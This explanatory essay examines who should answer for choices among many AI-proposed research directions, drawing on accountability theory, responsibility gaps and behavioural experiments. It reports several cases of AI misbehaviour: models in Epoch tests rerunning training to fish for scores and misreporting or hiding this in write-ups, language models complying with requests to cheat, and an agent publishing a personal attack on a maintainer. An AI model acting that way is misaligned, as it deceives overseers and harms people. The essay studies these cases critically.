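# Human Accountability for AI-Generated Choices: Naming the Person Who Decides Which Directions to Pursue

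## What it means to answer for a choice an AI system proposed

Human accountability for AI-generated choices is an arrangement for organisations whose AI systems propose more work than anyone could carry out. The system produces an option set, the full list of things the organisation might do. An identified person chooses from the list, and other people can require that person to explain the choice and bear consequences for it. The person chooses a direction, which is a goal or line of work to which the organisation commits money, time or authority. Employees or AI agents may then carry out the individual steps. AI agents are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Political scientists developed most of the ideas behind the arrangement for ministers and civil servants before these AI systems existed, and philosophers of computing later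 applied them to software.

A hypothetical company develops industrial materials. Every quarter its AI system reads the published literature and the company's own laboratory results and proposes 400 research directions, among them a cement that sets in the cold and a cheaper separator for batteries. The company can pay for three. Its research director picks the three, and the company records the choice under her name before any work begins. Laboratory staff and AI agents then run the simulations, order the chemicals and make the samples. She is the person the board asks if it later wants to know why the company spent the quarter on cement.

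### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on the subject use these words loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability alone.

A person is responsible for a duty, a choice or a result when it is properly attributed to them, whether or not anyone ever raises it with them. If the research director picks the cement, the choice is hers even if the board never mentions it. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) takes two conditions for responsibility from Aristotle. The person must have had enough control over the action and must have known what they were doing. When a machine causes a result that seems to call for blame and no person meets these conditions, philosophers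 speak of a responsibility gap. Some writers also use "responsibility" for mere causation. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example in which two bus passengers marry because a third left the seat between them empty. The third passenger is responsible for the marriage only in this causal sense, and nobody will ever ask them to account for it.

Accountability requires at least two parties. The director is accountable if the board can summon her, ask why she passed over the battery separator, and cut her budget if her answer is poor. An organisation can also make someone accountable for a harm they did not directly cause. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives rank, the ability to pay and the capacity to explain what happened as possible grounds for this.

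The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, which explains one of the organisation's principles for AI, describes liability as the adverse legal implications of what a person or organisation does or fails to do. Suppose a batch of the cement burns a customer's worker in a country where the manufacturer must pay whether or not anyone was careless. The company is liable, though the director may have chosen sensibly and satisfied the board. People often confuse liability with responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and then consider only who must compensate whom. An insurer that pays the worker still cannot explain why the company chose the cement.

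A reader setting up such an arrangement is likely to meet the RACI matrix (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), which is used in business. The "responsible" people do the work, and there may be several. Only the "accountable" person has authority to say yes or no, as Cranefield and Oren explain.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on AI accountability takes its definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was studying the European Union and complained that the word had become like "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable at all.

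Accountability involves two roles. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum need not be the actor's employer. Ministers, for example, answer to courts that do not employ them.

The actor first has an obligation, formal or informal, to inform the forum about their conduct and to explain and justify it. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can pass judgement, approving or condemning the account. Finally, the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine or a forced resignation to the discomfort of giving an account in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum may impose these consequences. An ombudsman, for instance, can usually only expose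 mismanagement, and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. On this view, a director whom the board praises every year is still accountable if the board could have imposed a sanction instead.

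This rules out several things that organisations call accountability. If the materials company published all 400 directions on its website, that would be transparency, since no particular forum would have to examine them. Consulting staff before making the choice would be participation. The OECD's use of the term also looks loose by this measure. It asks organisations to keep their AI systems working properly and to demonstrate this, for example with documents, and a company could do all of that without anyone asking it a question.

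One actor may have to answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The board may ask the director about returns, while a safety inspector may ask about solvents. Coeckelbergh would add the people a decision affects, who in his view have their own claim to hear the reasons for it.

### What an AI system can and cannot do in that relationship

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reduces the scheme to a test with three parts. A forum must be able to request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent. He finds all of them in Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could take a complaint to the king, with the threat of force behind them. Today's AI, he concludes, fails the whole test "in too many cases". Kun does not go through Bovens's parts one by one. Applied to a language-model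 system of 2026, his reasoning gives roughly this division:

| Part of the relationship | What a present AI system can do |
|---|---|
| Informing the forum | Supply logs, sources and rankings |
| Explaining and justifying | Produce reasons on request, with no guarantee that they are the real ones |
| Owing the explanation | Nothing; the duty rests on the people and companies that run the system |
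| Questioning the actor | Draft questions and check documents for a human forum |
| Passing judgement | Advise; the authority stays with the board, court or regulator |
| Facing consequences | Nothing; it has no money, office or liberty to lose |

AI systems have changed most in the explanations they offer. Kun's example of failure is a proprietary algorithm that the Houston Independent School District used to rate its teachers. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a rating, yet the ratings affected dismissals and pay, and it took the teachers about a decade to win in court. The research director is better placed because she can ask her system why it ranked the cement above the separator and get a long reply. But the reply does not establish that the reasons it gives produced the ranking.

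Better explanations would not give an AI system the obligation to answer for what it proposes. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher John Searle in treating accountability as an institutional status, like a company directorship. Institutions confer the status on those they expect to be able to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. Expertise alone is not enough, so a system that knows more chemistry than the research director is no closer to holding that status. On consequences, an engineering manager among the 27 AI professionals whose interviews they analysed said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

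*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) disagrees. It argues that an AI with property rights would have something to lose, so sanctions could deter it as they deter corporations, and that the law could require AI agents to carry registered capital or insurance against the damage they do. It concedes that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and return with new credentials. The disagreement is over whether an actor has to understand and feel a consequence, as Nguyen and colleagues hold, or whether the consequence only has to change its behaviour. The materials company does not need to settle this, because its system owns nothing and holds no office, so a board would have no sanction to apply to it. Kun's solution is that a responsible party answers to the forum and has to explain the AI system as part of that answer.

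### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is hard to assign when many people contributed to a choice. Suppose the cement fails at great expense. A vendor trained the model, an engineer wrote its instructions, an analyst removed duplicates from the list, the finance department set the budget and the director signed. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. The usual answers were to blame the most senior official or to blame everyone together. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each person on what they had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

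In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse, common in large organisations, that if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. A forum that accepts this from one person must accept it from all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly, because it may be impossible to say who caused a bad quarter but is probably possible to say who chose the cement after seeing the failed frost tests. He admits that however carefully a forum divides the blame, an organisation can do more harm than its members did individually. For the harm that individual blame doesn't cover, he proposes designating overseers in advance who answer for finding and correcting faults in the organisation's structure.

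Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that it is one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers can dismiss a fault as an unavoidable bug, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software firms can own a product while disclaiming liability for it. She feared that nobody would step forward to answer for a harm. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, applies the four barriers to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s.

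An AI agent can start further agents, which start others, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that this chain may grow faster than anyone can trace it. Only 15 of the 563 passages they coded from the literature and interviews support this claim, but they also cite a case where an agent's operator was hard to trace. An agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after its proposed code change was rejected. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator, so there was no one to answer people's questions.

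Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the highest official, pick any member to stand for all, or judge each official on their own contribution. He finds the individual approach morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to work out afterwards who did what. Naming the research director beforehand spares the board that work for one decision, the choice of the three directions. The vendor is still answerable for a defective model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sets a similar limit. It proposes a named person on every major decision about frontier AI so that responsibility is not lost in committees, but holds that this person should not be blamed for the failure of a whole institution. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person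 who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

### Choosing a direction and approving an output

An organisation can name a person as accountable for two different acts. One is approving an output, as a chemist does when checking a synthesis recipe before a robot runs it. The other is choosing a direction, as a research director does when committing the quarter's research to cement.

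Someone approving an item judges whether it is acceptable, usually against some standard, such as whether a recipe is safe. Choosing a direction requires comparing it with everything else on the list. All 400 proposals might be safe, legal and scientifically respectable, and someone who approved each of them would still not have said which three the company should fund. Much of the loss from a bad choice is also in work that never gets done, which inspecting the outputs won't reveal.

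Cranefield and Oren use a fictional earthquake to show how a direction can go wrong while individual actions look fine. A human operator sets the priorities for a fleet of rescue robots and drones, which plan their own routes. After a delivery of supplies arrives very late, the operator questions the robots and orders more frequent mapping flights, postponing the drones' maintenance to make room. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the failure to that order, which the operator gave without consulting a maintenance technician. Someone who only approved flights one at a time could easily have approved them all.

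Choosing which directions to pursue matters more when a system proposes many of them. In a laboratory with four ideas and money for three, having the ideas matters more than choosing among them, but when a company has 400 proposals, the selection determines nearly everything it will do. If nobody makes that selection, the company funds whatever the system ranked highest. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes the same result more likely even when somebody signs off on the decision.

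The director might protest that she did not write the list. According to Thompson, officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not set the alternatives, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson holds that limited alternatives do not remove responsibility, but that the forum must specify which ones were realistically available. The director's alternatives may have included funding only two directions, or funding one that the system never proposed.

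## Why require a named person

The materials company could choose which proposals to fund without naming one person as responsible. It could automatically fund the three its system ranks highest, or let a committee of eight choose and record the decision as the committee's. Naming the research director is justified only if it provides something these alternatives lack.

Management writers often assume that a named person is needed. In an article published by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in September 2026, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe recommended, "Name a human accountable for every decision." They reasoned that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept an AI agent in that role. They drew on an international panel of AI experts. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports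 the panel's votes on the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

The authors recommended naming a human, but the panel did not vote on that. An expert could agree with the statement and still prefer that the whole company answer for what its agents do. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from their decisions, which gives at least three candidates for the blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents that way for high-stakes decisions,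 but thought that in other contexts "it may be just fine". By her standard, a person is probably needed to choose three directions from 400 but not to reorder solvent.

The vote favours keeping people in charge of decisions, but requiring one named person needs its own arguments. Defenders of the requirement tend to make several without separating them: that nobody can sanction a machine, that the people affected deserve reasons, that people are more careful when they expect to be questioned, and that when several people share a duty, often none of them treats it as their own.

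### Sanctions, compensation and promises

An AI system has nothing to lose, so a board cannot punish it and an injured customer cannot collect damages from it. It also cannot make the kind of promise a board needs, one that gives the board a claim against somebody it can release from the promise or reproach for breaking it. The system can state that the cement project will stop if the samples fail a second frost test, and an engineer can write software that enforces the rule, but neither gives the board that claim. The company may have replaced the model by the time of the test.

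In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) compares approval by a colleague with approval by an AI agent in computer security, where an agent may find a flaw, write the repair and submit it for approval. A colleague who approves the repair has professional and legal duties, the organisation can question them, and a court can hear their testimony. If an agent approves it, nobody becomes responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. Dykstra adds that people admit when they don't know something, and their colleagues learn to read their hedges. Current AI systems write in nearly the same confident tone whether or not they have good grounds.

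An essay on AIhub traces some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Kant used it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, while engineers use it for a machine that runs without real-time direction. The essay applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between moral agents, who have duties, and moral patients, who can be harmed but not held accountable. It concludes that today's AI systems are at most moral patients.

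Engineers can correct an AI system directly, but someone has to decide what it did wrong, order the retraining and pay for it. Retraining may change a system's behaviour more reliably than a reprimand changes a manager's. Kun gives some support to relying on this kind of correction, because he thinks accountability exists to steer future conduct, and he includes updates to the AI system as the last stage of the process. But in his account, sanctions compel the responsible party to take part and make changes. A vendor that loses nothing when its model recommends a dangerous cement has less reason to fix the model.

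Legislators could also weaken the argument by requiring AI agents to hold capital or carry insurance, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes. An injured worker could then collect from that money. The argument is therefore a claim about present systems and present law.

Even for present systems, the argument shows only that some human or organisation must be accountable. On compensation it favours the organisation, because the materials company has assets and an insurer, while the research director's savings might not cover one serious injury claim. The company can also keep a ten-year commitment after she has left. The argument therefore rules out adopting the system's ranking with nobody accountable for it, but it gives no reason to prefer the director to the committee of eight.

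### Reasons for the people affected

The 400 proposals would benefit and endanger different people. Cement that sets in the cold would let builders in northern countries work for more of the year. The battery separator might make electric cars cheaper while exposing laboratory staff to a more hazardous solvent. With better chemistry, researchers can predict the exposure and the price, but chemistry can't determine how much exposure a cheaper battery is worth. When the company chooses a direction, it ranks these benefits and risks, and the people who bear the risks can reasonably ask why it ranked them that way.

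People affected by a choice need an answer from someone the company has authorised to make that choice and who could change it. A human spokesperson without that authority is a poor substitute. According to SmarterArticles, Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, the system approved or refused a loan and a worker explained the result to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one. Some customers had relevant facts that the system didn't have, such as a medical emergency that had caused a bankruptcy. They needed to tell someone who could act on those facts, and the worker often couldn't.

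Under this argument, the named person needs her own reasons for the decision as well as the authority to make it. *The decision no one authored* describes a recruiter who uses an AI system to help make decisions. Her firm can name her and the outcome is attributable to her, but she has not done the evaluative work that would give her reasons to defend. The essay calls the norm that requires this work "authorship". The research director would not meet this norm if she signed the system's top three proposals without weighing them. If a technician asked her why the solvent was an acceptable risk, she would have to ask the system.

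The board would still have to justify its choices if it wrote its values into the system. It could publish weights for revenue, staff exposure and emissions, and let the system rank proposals by them, but the people affected could still ask why the board decided that a point of revenue outweighs a given exposure. For routine choices, this approach may be fairer than relying on a director's judgement, since the weights stay the same from one quarter to the next. New research directions are harder because they raise conflicts that nobody had in mind when setting the weights.

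As that example suggests, a group can give reasons. Courts with several judges publish them, and so do parliamentary committees. If a direction affects many groups of people, a body that represents them may even have better standing than one employee. But eight members can vote for the cement for eight different reasons, and the minutes may then record a justification that none of them would defend under questioning. An individual therefore has a practical advantage, though this does not show that only an individual could satisfy the people affected.

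### Whether people who must answer take more care

A person who expects questions has a motive to prepare for them. Kun quotes Bovens, who says that officials often anticipate a forum's criticism and adjust their policies before it comes. Naming the research director gives the board someone to question afterwards, and if she responds as these officials do, it also improves her choice. Unlike the arguments about sanctions and reasons, this one depends on how an individual thinks, and psychologists have tested it.

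The classic test of accountability with automation is *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000). Participants carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. They made errors of omission when they missed a problem the aid had not flagged, and errors of commission when they followed the aid even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. The result supports naming a person, though simulated flight is very different from allocating a research budget. The aid could not write a persuasive defence of its advice. Participants could also check the advice by reading a gauge, whereas the director may wait years to learn whether the cement was a good choice.

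Accountability does not always improve judgement. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it encouraged careful, self-critical thought mainly when people knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for reasons, and more concerned with how people decided than with how things turned out. People who knew what the audience wanted tended to conform to it, and those who learned they were accountable only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already done. Accountability could even make a bias worse if the biased choice was the easiest to justify.

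These conditions apply to the materials company. If the chief executive has told everyone that the future is in batteries, the director will be tempted to fund the separator whatever she thinks of it. If the board names her only after the cement project has started, she has a motive to collect arguments for cement. The board would do better to name her before the system produces its list and to keep its favourites to itself.

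An AI recommendation creates a further difficulty because following it is easy to justify. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built an economic model in which a decision-maker treats an algorithm's recommendation as the default and incurs a penalty for departing from it. Their examples are a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment of a defendant and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. A manager in the interviews by Lee, Mutlu and Lee described the same pressure, saying that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The director is in a similar position. She can point to the ranking if she funds the top-ranked proposal and it fails, but not if she funds number 212. Naming her could therefore make her defer to the system more. The board can reduce the pressure by asking her to justify agreeing with the ranking as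 thoroughly as departing from it.

Without accountability, people may check AI recommendations less as the systems improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations, whose quality he also varied randomly. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended. Dell'Acqua did not vary whether the recruiters had to answer for their assessments, so the experiment does not show whether accountability would reduce this carelessness.

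### What people ask machines to do for them

A different set of experiments concerns honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, asked people to watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. Each participant earned one US cent for every point reported, so reporting ten sixes paid best whatever the die had shown. The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions. In the second study 801 participants took part, and those in the delegation conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did. The results of the two studies were nearly the same:

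| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes dataset | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

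In a summary under the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds that between a third and a half of those with the dial cheated as much as they could. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to deniability: people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the lie unstated, whereas those who write a rule to report every roll of one as a six can hardly avoid knowing that they have told the machine to lie. Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who had to write explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

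Choosing a direction resembles setting the dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. The director tells her agents to find a cement that sets at minus ten degrees, and they work out how. If the goal rewards quick results, they may skip the awkward durability tests without her telling them to. A record with her name beside the goal might make it harder for her to claim that she had no idea how the agents would pursue it, and Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make such claims easy. But they varied how people gave instructions, and did not test whether people give more honest ones when they expect to answer for them by name. Their experiments show that people can become less honest when they are distant from the act they order. It is a reasonable guess that naming them would counter this.

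Later experiments in the same paper suggest why the person in charge matters more when AI agents replace staff. The researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. When told to cheat fully in the die task and a second game about tax evasion, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, although they earned more by complying. The four language models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Those models are now old, and explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance. Still, a laboratory that replaces technicians with agents may lose people who would have refused an improper order, and must then rely more on whoever gives the orders.

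Köbis and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to choosing from a list. Participants saw how various agents had reported earlier rolls, then picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. So a person can get a dishonest result without writing any instruction, just by selecting an agent. Someone who reviewed only the director's instructions to her agents would miss this, so they would also need to ask about her selection.

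### One name or several

The evidence on care supports identifying individuals, but the materials company could do that by naming all eight committee members and questioning each separately. The reason to name only one person is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a duty to the others.

John Darley and Bibb Latané produced the best-known evidence in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard one of the group, whose voice was a recording, seem to have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Members of a funding committee have more time than bystanders and know their duty in advance, so nobody should expect the same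 percentages there. But each of the eight members could easily assume that another had read the toxicology report on the solvent, much as the students assumed that someone else would fetch help.

Communication within a group can also make its members behave worse. Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig found in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018) that people lied more when deciding in a group than when deciding alone, whether or not the other members profited from the lie. Communication was the main cause, and members offered one another more arguments for dishonesty than for honesty. This slightly weakens the case for a single name. A director who consults colleagues will hear the same arguments before she decides, though she would have to repeat them to the board as her own.

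MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues that accountability models based on finding a single culprit are breaking down as AI takes on more decisions. It proposes "narrative responsibility", in which organisations reconstruct how a failure happened, share ownership across teams and make reflection part of everyday work. This is a better way to learn from a failure with several causes. If the cement cracked because of poor training data, a hurried frost test and an optimistic summary, a board that only held the director responsible would fix none of those problems. Shared ownership is less useful while the project is still running. If the data team, the laboratory and the finance department each own part of the cement project, someone still needs the authority to cancel it.

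The September 2026 article recommends naming a human, but it also advises organisations to "Govern the system, not the agent", so that developers, the company deploying the agent and the people who defined its use share responsibility. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations, because a company can name someone far more easily than it can organise shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first. One of the panellists, Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, had called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a means of "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming a single human may also launder blame, by moving it from the company to the nearest employee. This criticism applies most to a company that names a single "owner" for everything an agent does. The two recommendations are compatible if the named person answers for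 one specific decision, such as which three directions to fund, and the others still answer for their own work.

Naming one person has drawbacks even when the company limits it properly. The director's seven colleagues may read less carefully once they know that the decision is hers, and responsibility would then be diffused among her advisers instead of a committee. A committee might also catch an error that she misses. The argument for naming one person is therefore stronger when that person hears from several others before deciding than when she decides alone. None of the experiments compared either arrangement with a committee choosing from an AI system's proposals, so the preference for naming one person over a few still rests partly on general experience of how organisations behave.

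### Whether people choose better than machines

Many people would say, more simply, that a human should choose because humans have better judgement. This is a separate argument about the quality of the choice. It could turn out to be false while the arguments for having someone answer for the choice remained sound.

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed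 the models it was studying too little text, and 22% of the runs returned no answer, which it then presented as a key finding about the models' abilities. A system like that could fill the materials company's list with attractive ideas and still be a poor guide to which of them would work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a further round in November. None of the six models met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, its overall ranking of AI models. A company therefore can't assume that a model with the best general scores is ready to do its research staff's work.

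A director who must decide whether to renew a project also depends on honest reports of its progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method of training AI models. Epoch compared their results with a human-written paper that neither model had seen. The better result achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A system that ranks options it wrote may misrepresent them in similar ways.

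This evidence may soon be out of date. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Epoch's tests are also only indirect evidence about whether a model or a research director would choose directions better, because they measure how well models do research tasks. A direct test would have each pick three directions from the same 400 and then compare the outcomes.

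If models become better than people at choosing projects, this argument for requiring a human disappears, and the requirement has a drawback, since a director who overrules a better ranking will on average choose worse projects. The other arguments do not weaken in the same way. A board still cannot penalize a better system by taking something away from it. A more accurate forecast of solvent exposure still does not settle how much exposure the technicians should accept, and eight committee members can still leave the reading to one another. The argument from care is the most vulnerable, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters assessed applicants less accurately when their AI was better. The director might then reasonably accept the system's ranking in most quarters, but she would have to answer for relying on it and for the checks that justified doing so.

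## Whether delegation to machines leaves nobody responsible

The arguments for naming the research director assume that she can be responsible for what follows from her choice. Some philosophers think delegating work to machines can make this impossible. Suppose the director funds the cold-setting cement, and the AI agents working on it replace an additive with a cheaper one that no person suggested. The new mixture gives off a gas that injures a technician. The director did not choose the additive, the vendor that trained the model did not know about the project, and the agents have nothing that a penalty could take away. Perhaps nobody had both the control and the knowledge that responsibility requires.

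### The argument from control and foresight

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its name and its usual form. People normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it does not. The operating manual tells the operator what to expect, which lets her control the machine. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. His argument runs:

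1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can sufficiently control and foresee it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can sufficiently control or foresee what it does.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses those records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading data itself. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its maker cannot remove errors like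 ordinary defects. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without adequate warnings. The manufacturer could have predicted that such lifts would sometimes strand people, even though nobody could have predicted that this lift would strand this executive on this afternoon. Matthias treats this as a separate matter, but it is the main one for the materials company, because the director decides whether the agents should work on cement at all and lets them choose the additives.

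Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who are clearly surrendering. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) presents his reasoning as a dilemma. Blaming the programmer or the commander is unfair because the weapon made its own decision, but blaming the weapon is irrational because punishment works through suffering and the weapon cannot suffer. Just war theory requires someone to be responsible for what happens in war, so Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

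The dilemma applies to few machines because, as Champagne and Tonkens emphasise, it covers only those that can choose their own ends and yet feel nothing. The cement agents do not choose their own ends; they look for means to an end that the director set. Sparrow's conclusion also depends on a premise about war that does not hold for most other activities. A laboratory, for example, may have an occasional accident that is nobody's fault without having to close.

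### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four. They also deny that learning machines created it. AI makes the old problem of many hands worse by involving more people and by being hard to understand. Naming the research director would help with some of the gaps more than others:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What naming the director could do |
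|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash of an automated car that nobody could individually predict or prevent | Nothing by itself, since a name does not create fault |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis | Give the technician someone who owes an explanation of the choice |
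| Public accountability | Public agents' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A government that relies on private companies' AI systems | Help if a public forum can question her and the vendor gives her the information |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI | Tell her in advance that the duty is hers |

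Naming the person who decides helps most with the gap in active responsibility, because it takes effect before anything has gone wrong, but it closes only part of that gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Similarly, the materials company can quickly tell the director what her duty is, but will need longer to make her able to fulfil it.

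Naming a person helps with moral accountability only where that person can explain the choice. The director can tell the technician why she chose cement, but if he asks why the agents changed the additive, she may have only their logs to show him. In public bodies, the explanation often has to come from a contractor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. A civil servant named as responsible would have known no more unless the contract entitled her to the answers.

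The culpability gap is the hardest to close by naming someone, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think unpredictability always excuses people. A commander can be culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians. So can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are to blame for relying on the machine, and they didn't need to foresee its particular acts to know that this was dangerous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want organisations to ensure that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person understands its abilities and limits and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Listing a name in a register meets this condition only if the person named has that understanding.

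### Whether those who deploy a machine are already responsible

Several philosophers reply to Matthias that there is no responsibility gap, because people chose to use the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, illustrates this with a driver who has epilepsy. He knows that he might have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. He has no control over the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he weighed the risk and decided to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. She cannot predict when or where it will kill civilians, but she knows, or should know, that it might.

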